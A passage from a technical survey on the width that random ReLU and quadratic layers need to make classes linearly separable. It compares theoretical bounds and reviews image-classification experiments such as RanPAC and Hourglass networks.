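⟨x, y⟩ = ½(|x|² + |y|² − |x − y|²) ≤ |x|² − δ²/2

The component of y along x is at least δ²/(2|x|) less than |x|, so a hyperplane perpendicular to x separates the two points.

The readout weights are then chosen one at a time, starting with the shortest point. The unit for x gets a positive weight if x is in class A and a negative one if x is in class B, large enough in magnitude to outweigh what the units of shorter points contribute at x. It doesn't have to offset the units of longer points, because at x those of the other class output zero and those of x's own class push the score in the right direction.

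A random layer contains all these units if it is wide enough. Suppose the rows are random unit vectors and the offsets are uniform between −R and R, where R is the length of the longest point. A single unit then works for a given point with probability at least

p = (1/(8(d − 1))) · (δ²/(8R²))^d

and ln(n/η)/p units include one for every point with probability at least 1 − η. Any other units do no harm, because the readout can give them zero weight. For Gaussian rows with a wider range of offsets, the sufficient width is 30√d times larger. For infinite classes, the number of small balls needed to cover them takes the place of n.

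For the XOR points, R is √2, δ is 2 and p is 1/128, so 767 units suffice with 99 percent probability. If the same four points lie in a plane inside ten-dimensional space, the bound rises to about 452 million, because the unit for x must have a row that points roughly towards x, and such rows become exponentially rare as d grows. For these four points, the increase is an artefact of the proof, because with Gaussian rows the outputs depend only on each row's two components in the plane of the points, and those have the same distribution for every d.

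The guaranteed margin is tiny because each readout weight has to outweigh all the earlier ones. It falls roughly like (1 + 2R/γ₀)^(−n), where γ₀ = δ²/(8Rd). For the XOR points it is about 0.00002. For a hundred points in the plane with the same R and δ, it is below 10⁻¹²³, too small for any training procedure in ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. The best hyperplane may have a much larger margin than this construction gives, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

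### From the dimension to the Gaussian width

A second theorem by Ghosal and colleagues replaces d in the exponent with

k = C(32R/δ²)²(w² + R²)

where w is the Gaussian width of the classes together with all the differences between their points, and C does not depend on d. For n points, w² is at most of order R² log n, so the sufficient width is a power of n whose exponent depends on R and δ.

The proof uses a random projection, although the layer never reduces the dimension. A Gaussian row v in d dimensions has the same distribution as Gᵀu, where G is a Gaussian matrix with k rows and u is an independent random unit vector in k dimensions. Since ⟨Gᵀu, x⟩ = ⟨u, Gx⟩, a random hyperplane in d dimensions divides the data the same way a random hyperplane in k dimensions divides their random projection. If k is large enough, the projection nearly preserves the lengths of the points and the distances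 between the classes. The argument about cutting off one point then works in k dimensions, so suitable directions are exponentially rare in k instead of d.

This separation theorem uses a Johnson-Lindenstrauss argument. The projection keeps a gap between the classes, so useful units are not too rare, and ReLU then separates the classes. However, the constants are large. For the XOR points, (32R/δ²)² is 128, so unless C is very small, the second bound improves on the first only when d is in the hundreds or more.

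### Two layers and small cells

The projection argument comes from Dirksen and colleagues, who had earlier studied bounded classes with a gap, using two random ReLU layers. They assume that both classes lie in a ball of radius 1, and λ is again the largest possible offset in the first layer.

A random hyperplane passes between a point of class A and a point of class B with probability at least of order δ/λ, so about that fraction of the first layer's units output zero at the class B point and a clearly positive number at the class A point. The units need offsets because no hyperplane through the origin passes between two points on the same ray from the origin. The probability that a pair gets too few such units falls exponentially with the width, so a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs is enough for all of them.

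For each point c of class B, the outputs of the units that are zero at c add up to zero at c and to a positive number at every point of class A. So after the first layer, each point of class B has a hyperplane that separates it from all of class A. Dirksen and colleagues compare the hull of class A to a planet and the points of class B to satellites around it. The classes may still not be linearly separable, because the points of class B can surround the hull of class A.

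For each satellite, the second layer needs a unit that is positive on that satellite and zero on the entire planet. The sum of these units' outputs is zero on class A and positive on class B, so a single hyperplane separates the classes. Such units are rare, and the bound on the probability that a random hyperplane cuts off a given satellite falls exponentially with the squared Gaussian width of the sets it must divide. This is again because of the projection, whose output dimension k must grow with the squared width, and a random direction in k dimensions succeeds with a probability exponentially small in k.

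For finite classes with n_A and n_B points, the sufficient width of the first layer is of order

(λ/δ)⁸ log(n_A n_B/η)

The second layer's width grows roughly as a power of n_A, with an exponent of order λ⁶δ⁻⁸ log(λ/δ). The range λ has to grow only like √log(1/δ), but halving the gap δ multiplies the exponent by more than 256. The guaranteed margin also shrinks as a power of n_A, a large improvement on the one-layer theorem, where it shrinks exponentially with the number of points.

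These formulas show how the width scales, but they do not give usable widths. If every unspecified constant were 1, the formulas would give a second-layer width of more than 10,000 digits for two classes of 5,000 points with a gap of 0.5. Dirksen and colleagues expect a better exponent is possible, since other work shows networks can memorize arbitrary labels with as many neurons as points, up to logarithmic factors.

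For infinite classes, the proof covers each class with small cells of radius of order δ²/λ and applies the first-layer argument to the centres. The hyperplane that cuts off a centre from class A has a margin, also of order δ²/λ, so it cuts off the entire cell if the layer maps every point of the cell to within that distance of the centre's image. The proof uses local distance preservation to guarantee this. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the matrix only has to avoid stretching short distances much, which a first layer of width proportional to d ensures.

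Dirksen and colleagues contrast this approach with looking for random hyperplanes that pass between two whole cells, which are much rarer than those that pass between two centres. Distance preservation is a property of all the units together. In this proof it only extends the separation of finitely many centres to all the points around them.

The size of the cells also affects the second layer. If the classes consist of balls of radius r, a width exponential in r²d is sufficient for this layer, so the radius must shrink like 1/√d to avoid exponential growth with the dimension. For general classes, the exponent contains the squared Gaussian widths, which are of order d at worst but of order log n for classes inside the convex hull of n points.

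A refinement allows larger cells far from the other class and treats the two classes differently. For example, let class A be a small ball at the origin and class B a thin sphere of radius 1 around it. The number of cells needed to cover the sphere grows exponentially with d. The second layer's width depends on that number only through its logarithm, so the width does not grow exponentially if the ball's radius is at most of order 1/√d.

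### Subspaces and a quadratic layer

The exponential bounds hold for classes of any shape. Xu and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound for one special shape. Each class is an r-dimensional subspace without the origin, the two subspaces meet only at the origin, and the layer squares each output of a Gaussian matrix. If θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces, a width of order

r³ log(r/η)/sin²θ

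is enough. There is no gap, since the subspaces come arbitrarily close to each other near the origin, and no uniform margin either. Halving an input divides its score by four.

With readout weights v₁, …, v_m, the score of x is the sum of vᵢ⟨gᵢ, x⟩², where gᵢ is row i of the matrix. Xu and colleagues set vᵢ to 1 if gᵢ has a longer projection onto the first subspace than onto the second, and to −1 otherwise. For x in the first subspace, the rows with weight 1 give larger squares on average, so the expected score is positive, and for x in the second subspace it is negative. A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality then shows that chance fluctuations don't reverse the sign in any direction of either subspace.

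If the readout weights can be arbitrary, even fewer units suffice. The two subspaces together span 2r dimensions. The quadratic functions on that space form a vector space of dimension r(2r + 1), and that many random squares span it with probability 1. One of these functions is |u|² − |v|², where x = u + v with u in the first subspace and v in the second. It is positive on the first subspace and negative on the second. So 2r² + r units are enough at any angle, which is 210 for r = 10, and three units separate the two lines through the XOR points. The readout weights may have to be very large if the angle is small.

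For K subspaces, Xu and colleagues separate each class from all the others by replacing r with (K − 1)r, which must be less than d/2.

They also tested other nonlinear functions on artificial data, drawing 5,000 points from each of two or three random subspaces. With each function, a linear readout classified all training and test points correctly once the layer was wide enough. Squaring needed noticeably fewer units than the other functions. The width ReLU needed grew with r and the number of classes in much the same way as for squaring. This suggests that polynomial growth is not limited to squaring, although the theorem doesn't cover ReLU.

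The experiments on images are harder to interpret. In one of them, Xu and colleagues first trained a network to place the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in nearly perpendicular subspaces of about ten dimensions each. A random layer of up to 4,096 units on top of this network then gave about 99 percent accuracy, but the trained network had already supplied the structure that the theorem assumes.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues applied random layers to 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes. On both datasets, the readout fitted the labels almost perfectly with 2,048 to 4,096 units, although CIFAR-10 images have four times as many dimensions. They take this as a sign that the width depends on the dimension of the classes and not on d. But by Cover's count, a linear readout of 4,096 features can fit half of all possible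 two-class labellings of 8,192 points in general position. A near-perfect fit to 10,000 training images is therefore weak evidence that the layer separated whole classes.

### Classes that extend to infinity

Liu and Yang (November 2026) allow classes of unbounded size. They first show that a ReLU network with chosen rather than random weights can separate two classes with a positive margin exactly when finitely many closed convex pieces can cover each class, with every piece of one class at a positive distance from every piece of the other.

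Two layers are always enough for such classes. The first layer has one unit for each pair of pieces from opposite classes, which outputs zero on the piece of class A and at least δ/4 on the piece of class B. The second layer has one unit for each piece of class A. It sums the first-layer outputs for the pairs that include that piece, subtracts the sum from δ/4 and applies ReLU, which gives δ/4 on the piece and zero on all of class B.

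One layer may not be enough, whatever its width and weights. Take the eight corner regions of three-dimensional space in which every coordinate is at least 1 or at most −1, and put a region in class A if the product of its coordinates is positive and in class B otherwise. The classes are 2 apart. Far from the origin, the output of a one-layer network grows in proportion to the distance. Liu and Yang show that if the network classifies every point correctly, this growth must be zero in every direction, because opposite regions have opposite labels. The output is then constant along each ray far from the origin. Crossing the plane x₁ = 0 there changes the output by an amount that depends only on the units whose hyperplanes are parallel to that plane, so the change is the same whatever the signs of x₂ and x₃. But to match the labels, the output must increase as x₁ goes from negative to positive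 when x₂x₃ is positive, and decrease when x₂x₃ is negative. The one-layer theorem of Ghosal and colleagues shows that this obstacle doesn't arise for bounded classes.

A random ReLU network of any fixed depth and width also fails, with probability 1, to separate some classes that two chosen units can separate. For example, let class B be the half-infinite strip where x₁ ≥ 0 and |x₂| ≤ ½, and let class A be the two parallel strips where x₁ ≥ 0 and 1 ≤ |x₂| ≤ 2. The units ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) separate them, because their sum is |x₂| and a threshold of ¾ divides the classes.

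A Gaussian row almost never gives a hyperplane exactly parallel to the strips, so each hyperplane of the first layer crosses the strips within some finite distance or misses them altogether. Beyond the last crossing, every unit is either positive on all three strips or zero on all of them, so the layer is a linear map plus a shift. The same is true of every later layer. Such a map sends (t, 0), the midpoint of (t, 1) and (t, −1), to the midpoint of their images, so the image of a class B point lies in the hull of the images of class A.

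If the strips end at x₁ = T, a random layer can separate them, but the width that suffices by Ghosal and colleagues' first theorem grows roughly like T⁴.

To exclude cases like the infinite strips, Liu and Yang require that the difference cone of each pair of opposite pieces not contain two exactly opposite directions. This cone contains every direction from a point of one piece to a point of the other, and the limits of such directions. The strips violate the condition because both horizontal directions are limits. Bounded convex pieces with a gap always satisfy it. Liu and Yang prove that the condition holds exactly when a random hyperplane has some chance of separating the two pieces with a margin.

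Under this condition, two random ReLU layers separate the classes with probability at least 1 − η if the widths are at least

θ₁(1 + ω² + log(48 n_A n_B/η)) and θ₂(1 + ω²)

up to a constant. Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of pieces, and ω is the largest Gaussian width of the unit directions in any difference cone. The factors θ₁ and θ₂ depend on the gap, the number of pieces, the range of the offsets and how narrow the cones are. If these stay fixed, both widths grow only linearly with ω², whereas Dirksen and colleagues' second layer grows exponentially with the squared Gaussian width. However, θ₂ is exponential in n_B·(1 + R/δ)², where R is now the largest distance from the origin to the nearest point of any piece. The guaranteed margin is exponentially small in the same quantity.

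The first layer again cuts off each piece of class B from all of class A, and the improvement comes from the second layer. Dirksen and colleagues need individual units that happen to repeat one of these cuts. Liu and Yang combine all the cuts into one polynomial that is positive on one class and negative on the other. They write it as an average over random ReLU units, each weighted by a function of its row, so no unit has to separate anything alone. A finite layer approximates this average on both classes at once, with an error proportional to the Gaussian width divided by the square root of the number of units. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many units.

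### Lower bounds and measured widths

For some classes, the width must grow with ω². In Liu and Yang's example, class A consists of a circular cone in r dimensions that opens to the right from the point 3/2 on the first axis, and the point −½ on that axis. Class B is its mirror image through the origin. The convex hulls of both classes contain the segment from −½ to ½, so no hyperplane separates the classes.

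If the first layer has fewer than r units, its matrix sends some directions to zero. When one of these directions lies inside the cone, a distant point x in class A and its opposite −x in class B have the same output, and no later layer can tell them apart. To avoid this with probability at least 1 − η, the layer needs at least

(1 − η)·r·sin²α

units, where α is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. A similar argument gives the same bound for the second layer, so widening one layer doesn't make up for a narrow other one. With α = 45 degrees, r = 1,000 and η = 0.01, each layer needs at least 495 units. For a fixed angle, ω² is also proportional to r, so the linear growth in the theorem is the best possible for these classes.

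Liu and Yang measured the necessary widths on XOR classes in 1,024 dimensions. Each class consists of two flat discs, and the four centres lie at (±1, ±½) in a plane, with opposite corners in the same class. The gap is 1. Every disc extends 0.1 along one axis perpendicular to that plane and less along r − 2 others, so the difference cones span up to r dimensions. Liu and Yang drew 200 random networks for each setting and counted a draw as a success only if they could certify that the readout separated the entire discs. For r = 128, the table shows the pair of widths with the smallest sum that succeeded in at least 190 draws.

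| Squared Gaussian width ω² | First-layer width | Second-layer width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 80 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 112 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 160 |
| 3.0 | 56 | 256 |

They then held ω² at about 0.5 and increased r from 32 to 512, shrinking the discs' shorter axes to compensate. The selected widths were 16 and 24 every time. The necessary width thus depended on how far the discs extended in all directions combined, not on the number of directions.

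The second layer's width grew faster than 1 + ω² over this range, so these measurements don't confirm linear growth for that layer. They don't contradict the theorem either, because the widths it gives as sufficient are far larger. With the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, θ₂ would be about 5 × 10²¹ for these classes.

### What sets the width

The four results make different trade-offs between the generality of the classes and the growth of the width.

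| Theorem | Classes | Random layers | Growth of the sufficient width | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirksen and colleagues | Bounded, with a gap | Two ReLU | Second layer exponential in squared Gaussian width | Exponentially small in squared Gaussian width |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Bounded, with a gap | One ReLU | Exponential in squared Gaussian width | Exponentially small in the number of points or cells |
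| Xu and colleagues | Two r-dimensional subspaces | One quadratic | r³ log r | None that is uniform |
| Liu and Yang | Finitely many convex pieces with gaps, possibly unbounded | Two ReLU | Linear in ω², exponential in the number of pieces | Exponentially small in the number of pieces |

In every theorem with a gap, the sufficient width grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The gap appears in an exponent in the bounds of Dirksen and colleagues and of Liu and Yang, and in Ghosal and colleagues' second theorem. In Ghosal and colleagues' first theorem, the exponent is d and the gap is in the base, so halving the gap multiplies the sufficient width by 4^d, which is 16 in the plane and about a million in ten dimensions.

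The complexity of the classes can mean either their Gaussian width or the number of pieces, and different theorems suit each measure. Liu and Yang's bound suits two classes made of a few large discs, but not thousands of scattered points with mixed labels, because every point may count as a piece.

For finite sets of points, all these bounds can be far too large. Parity with 20 coordinates has a gap of 2, and Ghosal and colleagues' first theorem requires about 3 × 10³⁵ units for it, but one random Fourier feature per point is enough. When the classes contain infinitely many points, a finite layer cannot have one unit per point, and the shape of the classes can matter more than the gap. Discs with a gap of 1 needed a few dozen units, but no finite width separates the infinite strips, which have a gap of ½.

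## What do experiments with wide random layers show?

In experiments on images, a frozen random layer followed by a nonlinear function usually raises the test accuracy of a linear readout by a few percentage points. Without the nonlinear function, the layer does not improve accuracy. Most of these layers have about 10,000 units, far fewer than the general width theorems require, and their inputs are features from a large pretrained network instead of raw images.

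### A random layer on a pretrained network

Newer methods still use *RanPAC* as a baseline. It learns new classes in batches, without returning to earlier images, and updates only the readout. A vision transformer (an image network with the same basic design as language models) turns each image into 768 features. *RanPAC* then maps these features into 10,000 dimensions with a random Gaussian matrix and applies a ReLU.

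The readout comes from ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error of the predicted labels plus λ times the squared size of the weights. If the columns of H hold the layer's outputs for the training images and the rows of Y hold their labels, the best weights are

(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹HY

Both HHᵀ and HY are sums over images, so the method can add each new image to them and then discard it. For a given λ, it ends with the same weights as a regression on all the images at once. Forgetting therefore plays almost no role, and the experiments essentially compare linear readouts with and without a random layer. The full method also adapts the transformer to the first group of classes by training a small number of added parameters.

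On seven benchmarks, the full method made 20 to 62 percent fewer errors than an earlier method that assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. The random layer accounts for only part of this improvement, because ridge regression alone improves on class averages by correcting for correlations between features (decorrelation). The table shows test accuracy as the two changes are added in turn, with the transformer adapted in every case.

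| Data set | Nearest class average | Ridge regression | Random layer and ridge regression | Errors removed by the random layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 92.2% | 17% |
| ImageNet-R | 70.1% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 15% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.7% | 57.7% | 62.4% | 11% |
| CUB (birds) | 85.4% | 86.6% | 90.3% | 28% |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% | 22% |
| VTAB | 88.2% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 22% |
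| Stanford Cars | 40.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 17% |

The 62 percent figure comes from Stanford Cars, where the earlier method reached 41.4 percent. Ridge regression without a random layer accounts for about 32 of the 36 points gained there. On OmniBenchmark the random layer matters more, adding 5.6 points while decorrelation adds 0.9. Without the adaptation phase, the random layer removes 4 to 19 percent of the errors.

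The method used to fit a linear classifier can affect accuracy more than the random layer does. On the unadapted features of Stanford Cars, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent reached 51.7 percent accuracy and ridge regression reached 62.2 percent, although both methods choose from the same set of boundaries. Comparing a random layer with a poorly fitted linear baseline would therefore overstate the layer's benefit. The table avoids this problem because its last two accuracy columns use the same regression.

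In tests with three other pretrained networks on the same seven data sets, the random layer improved accuracy in 19 of 21 cases and lowered it in the other two, by 1.1 and 0.2 points. The largest gain was on DomainNet, a collection of images from 345 classes in six styles such as photographs, sketches and clip art, where accuracy rose from 55.2 to 66.6 percent.

Different draws of the random matrix gave almost identical final accuracy, as one would expect from a layer wide enough to approximate its kernel closely.

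These accuracies are for test images. On four of the seven data sets, a good fit to the training images would mean little, because the layer has more units than there are training images.

### Removing the nonlinear function

On ImageNet-R, accuracy rose with the width of the layer when the layer applied ReLU or squared its outputs. Without either nonlinearity, the readout did no better than on the original 768 features, even when the matrix was very wide, as the earlier proof about linear maps predicts. The method chose λ from 17 powers of ten using held-out training images, so the gains with width are unlikely to come from a change in the scale of the features.

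In *LoRanPAC*, Peng, Agterberg and colleagues (2024) found that random ReLU features, which combine a random matrix with ReLU, did better than the original features, ReLU applied directly to those features, and a linear random expansion. *DeepAFL* (2026) also tests the role of nonlinearity, in a deeper network designed to learn from data that stay on many separate devices. Its layers combine random matrices, nonlinear functions and trainable transformations. Without the nonlinear functions, accuracy hardly changed as the number of layers grew.

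Another experiment in *RanPAC* suggests that the nonlinear function helps by capturing interactions between features. When only the first 100 features of each image were used, a readout on all their pairwise products was much more accurate than one on the features themselves, and a random nonlinear layer recovered most of the improvement. The product x₁x₂ separates the XOR points in the same way. Forming all the products of 768 features would give about 590,000 numbers, or half that without duplicates, so using a random layer instead takes less computation.

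The paper's theoretical argument for width doesn't fit these results. An appendix bounds the probability that the scaled inner product of two projected vectors differs from the original by more than a given amount. The bound shrinks as the width m grows, so the projected inner products approach the original ones, much as in the lemma. The paper instead treats the bound as evidence that inner products become more distinct in wider layers.

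A second argument in the appendix uses Markov's inequality, but this gives only an upper limit on the probability of a large inner product, so a limit that rises with m can't show that large inner products become more likely. Without scaling, inner products grow in proportion to m on average, but all by the same factor, so the angles between points stay about the same. The layer without a nonlinear function didn't help, though it should have if random matrices alone made points more distinct.

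### How accuracy depends on width

On CIFAR-100 without adaptation, ridge regression on the original 768 features reaches 87.0 percent. The random ReLU layer needs more than 1,250 units to do better.

| Width of the random layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 71.6% |
| 400 | 83.9% |
| 800 | 86.2% |
| 1,250 | 86.8% |
| 2,500 | 87.7% |
| 5,000 | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 88.8% |
| 15,000 | 89.0% |

A layer with 800 units is slightly wider than its input but still loses accuracy. For any given input, about half of the units output zero, so only about 400 numbers remain to describe 768 features. The layer starts to help at roughly twice the input dimension, when about as many units are active as there are features. *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection* (2025) similarly concludes from analysis that a random ReLU layer as wide as its input has no expected advantage over linear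 regression.

In these measurements, λ was 100 for every width and the outputs weren't scaled by 1/√m, so part of the gain in the table may come from weaker regularization.

Peng and colleagues later tried much wider layers, using 100,000 units. They found that accuracy continued to rise with width, but the regression became numerically unstable. The eigenvalues of HᵀH ranged from about 10¹¹ down to about 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 10¹⁶, near the limit of what standard 64-bit arithmetic can resolve. With more units than images, a readout should be able to fit the training labels exactly, but the training error exploded when the smallest eigenvalues appeared, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Discarding the smallest 5 percent or more of the singular values of H made the method stable again.

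Li and colleagues argue that selecting random units works better than adding more of them. Their method draws blocks of candidate units and calculates how much each block would reduce the remaining error on the first group of classes. It keeps the best block that passes a threshold, then repeats. With 10,000 units and no adaptation of the transformer, the selected layer was 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a purely random one on all four data sets. On ImageNet-R, accuracy was 70.1 percent with the selected layer and 63.0 percent with the random one.

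Units selected by an older, stricter criterion did worse than purely random ones on three of the four data sets, which Li and colleagues attribute to the selected units specializing too much in the first classes. Their comparison doesn't include ridge regression on the original features, so it shows how much better selected units are than random ones but not how much the random layer itself adds. They also report that a random layer of 100,000 units needs tens of times more graphics memory than their selected layer.

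Stacking random layers doesn't replace learning either. When *DeepAFL* used only random features, adding layers brought negligible gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and a limited gain on the simpler CIFAR-10.

### The Hourglass network

Chen and colleagues, who justify their network with the lemma and Cover's theorem, use the random matrix differently, with no nonlinear function directly after it. Theirs is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to a running vector. In a conventional block, the hidden layer is wider than the running vector. Chen and colleagues instead lengthen the running vector and pass each correction through a narrower hidden layer, which gives the network its name, "Hourglass". The random matrix first maps the input to the length of the running vector.

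Hourglass networks were tested mainly on removing noise from images and increasing their resolution. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which one additional decibel means about 21 percent less squared error. On noisy 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs, an Hourglass network reached 22.31 decibels with 66 million parameters. The best conventional network needed about 76 million for the same score.

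The expansion is small in this task. An image has 3,072 numbers, and the running vector has either 3,546 or 3,075. Nine of the 21 best Hourglass networks that Chen and colleagues list, including the highest-scoring one, use 3,075, which adds only three dimensions to the input.

The networks differ far more in depth. At about 37.7 million parameters, the conventional network has one block with 3,075 hidden units and reaches 21.41 decibels. The Hourglass network has four blocks with 765 hidden units each and reaches 22.21 decibels, which is about 17 percent less squared error. The search only included conventional networks with hidden layers wider than their running vector, so it did not test several narrow blocks on a vector of 3,072 numbers. These results are evidence for deeper networks with narrow blocks, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adding dimensions.

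The input for increasing the resolution of images has 768 numbers, so the expansion is larger. The parameter counts imply that the conventional networks also begin with a matrix, here from 768 to 3,072 dimensions, so both designs expand the input at least fourfold. Comparing Hourglass networks with each other better isolates the effect of the running vector's length. With five blocks of 115 hidden units, lengthening the vector from 3,546 to 4,576 raised the score by 0.016 decibels and added 5.1 million parameters. Widening the hidden layers to 270 units instead raised it by 0.026 decibels and added 5.5 million.

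Chen and colleagues compared a frozen input matrix with a trained one for noise removal, in a single configuration with a running vector of 3,546 numbers and five blocks of 270 units. Freezing the matrix reduced the trainable parameters from 31.36 million to 20.47 million, and the trained version did only marginally better. This supports the proposal to freeze the matrix, at least for this task and size.

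The lemma isn't needed to explain this result, because a Gaussian matrix that expands its input loses no information and the trained layers after it can adapt to the transformation. The matrix is also far from an isometry on the whole input space. By the bounds on average stretch factors, a matrix from 3,072 to 3,546 dimensions can shrink some directions to about 7 percent of their length and nearly double others. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with padding the input with zeros. They observe that conventional networks can also benefit from a random input matrix that keeps the dimension the same, so mixing the pixels may help for reasons unrelated to dimension.

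The experiments do not test Cover's theorem, because none of them measures whether a random expansion makes classes linearly separable. Removing noise and increasing resolution involve no classes. The one task with classes uses handwritten digits. The network turns each digit into a standard image of that digit and then classifies the result, but Chen and colleagues compare the two designs on this task by image quality. A linear expansion cannot make classes linearly separable if they were not already.

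### Projecting trained features into fewer dimensions

The lemma is usually applied to random matrices that reduce the dimension. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) trained three networks on a task, froze them, multiplied their final features by a scaled Gaussian matrix, and trained a new linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they also reduced the features with principal component analysis and with a trained matrix. The table shows the strongest compression for each network.

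| Network and task | Dimensions | All features | Random matrix | Principal components | Trained matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 images | 2,048 to 128 | 82.40% | 80.19% | 81.21% | 80.51% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 images | 768 to 64 | 94.02% | 93.28% | 93.98% | 93.42% |
| BERT, inference between sentences | 768 to 64 | 83.74% | 83.64% | 83.70% | 83.98% |

A random matrix chosen without using the data does nearly as well as the two methods fitted to the data. In their abstract, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov give the loss at up to sixteenfold compression as about 1 percent, but the one network compressed that far lost 2.2 points. They used a single random seed, so differences of one or two tenths of a point are weak evidence. That includes the 0.19-point gain for BERT at 512 dimensions, which they interpret as the projection filtering out noise.

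The margin between classes explains these results better than preserved distances, which would need more dimensions than the experiments used. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, the formula from the lemma's proof requires at least 260 dimensions even for ε = 1, but the classes stayed separable in 128. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov point to neural collapse, the observation that late in training the features of each class contract towards their average and the averages spread apart. These classes have wide margins, and the dimension needed to keep most points on the correct side of a boundary doesn't grow with the number of points.

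Their experiment is therefore good evidence that training had already made the classes easy to separate. *RanPAC* found that a linear projection from 768 to 500 dimensions lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R. Both experiments used vision transformers of the same size, but the one in *RanPAC* had not learned the ImageNet-R classes, so its margins were probably smaller. The data sets and readouts also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

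Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov conclude that networks need many dimensions for training but not for representing the solution. They propose training small networks to produce the projected features directly, but leave this for future work. Their results cover only the final layer and tasks with fewer classes than features.

Two studies from 2026 use random projection to reduce the number of features. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* applies it before the readout of an image classifier. Accuracy with the projection was 2.0 points higher in one of three comparisons and 0.5 and 0.2 points lower in the others, so its main benefit is saved memory. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* uses the features of vision networks to predict brain activity, and varies the projection size for one network. Predictions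 from that network improved quickly as the number of random dimensions grew, and at 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions they matched those from the full features.

### Sparse expansion and noise within a class

Some brains also expand their inputs. In the fruit fly's olfactory system, signals pass through seemingly random connections to a larger number of neurons, and only the few percent that are most strongly driven stay active. Mukherjee and Huberman (2022), in *Why Neural Networks Work*, argue that a random ReLU layer with offsets works in much the same way, because the matrix expands the input and the offsets act as thresholds that set most outputs to zero. They follow Sanjoy Dasgupta in calling this "expand-and-sparsify", and cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma only for projections into fewer dimensions.

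Their main evidence is a theorem by Dasgupta and Christopher Tosh about layers of step units, with thresholds that make each of the m units respond to a fraction k/m of the inputs, so an input activates k units on average. The network's prediction is the average of the active units' readout weights, and each weight is the average of the target function over the inputs that activate its unit. If the inputs lie on an r-dimensional surface and k is much larger than log m, the error is at most of order

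(k/m)^(1/r)

The bound depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of input coordinates. But with k fixed, halving the bound takes 2^r times as many units, about a thousand times as many for r = 10. Mukherjee and Huberman suggest that expand-and-sparsify explains why one can remove many weights from trained networks and why dropout (randomly switching off units in training) helps. They present these as conjectures that need testing.

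But expansion through a random nonlinear layer can also increase the variation within a class relative to the distance between classes. Suppose noise rotates an input by 10 degrees, the centres of two classes are perpendicular, and all vectors have equal length. The table compares the squared distance between the clean and noisy inputs with the squared distance between the class centres, before and after a very wide random layer.

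| Representation | Squared distance due to noise, relative to that between classes |
|---|---|
| Original input | 1.5% |
| ReLU without offsets | 2.1% |
| Step units, half of them active | 11% |
| Step units, 5 percent active | 15% |
| Step units, 1 percent active | 19% |

A step unit close to its threshold can switch after a tiny change in the input. For small angles between inputs, the number of units that switch grows in proportion to the angle, while the squared distance between the inputs grows with the square of the angle, so the layer greatly amplifies small disturbances. Raising the thresholds makes this worse, because a larger share of the few active units lies close to the threshold. ReLU amplifies noise far less because its output changes gradually.

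These ratios don't directly give error rates, because a readout can average over thousands of units. The new nonlinear features may also help more than the noise hurts, as they did in most of the experiments on pretrained features. But those features add little for a linear readout when the classes already form tight, well-separated clusters.

How well a wide layer works also depends on whether its connections are random. *The self-organized learning of noisy environmental stimuli requires distinct phases of plasticity* summarizes a 2014 analysis by Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky, which found that a larger and sparser representation greatly reduces noise and makes classification reliable if the connections match the way the stimuli are organized. A matrix drawn without looking at the data doesn't match that organization. Li and colleagues get closer by using the first classes to decide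 which random units to keep.

Later work on the cerebellum, where relatively few input fibres feed many more granule cells, often models this expansion as a random layer. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* uses a Gaussian matrix, a threshold and ReLU in most of its simulations, and in others it gives each cell only a few inputs. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* finds that expansion sped up learning when each granule cell received few inputs, but not when it received many. The cells' activity was about equally sparse in both cases, so sparse activity can't explain the difference.
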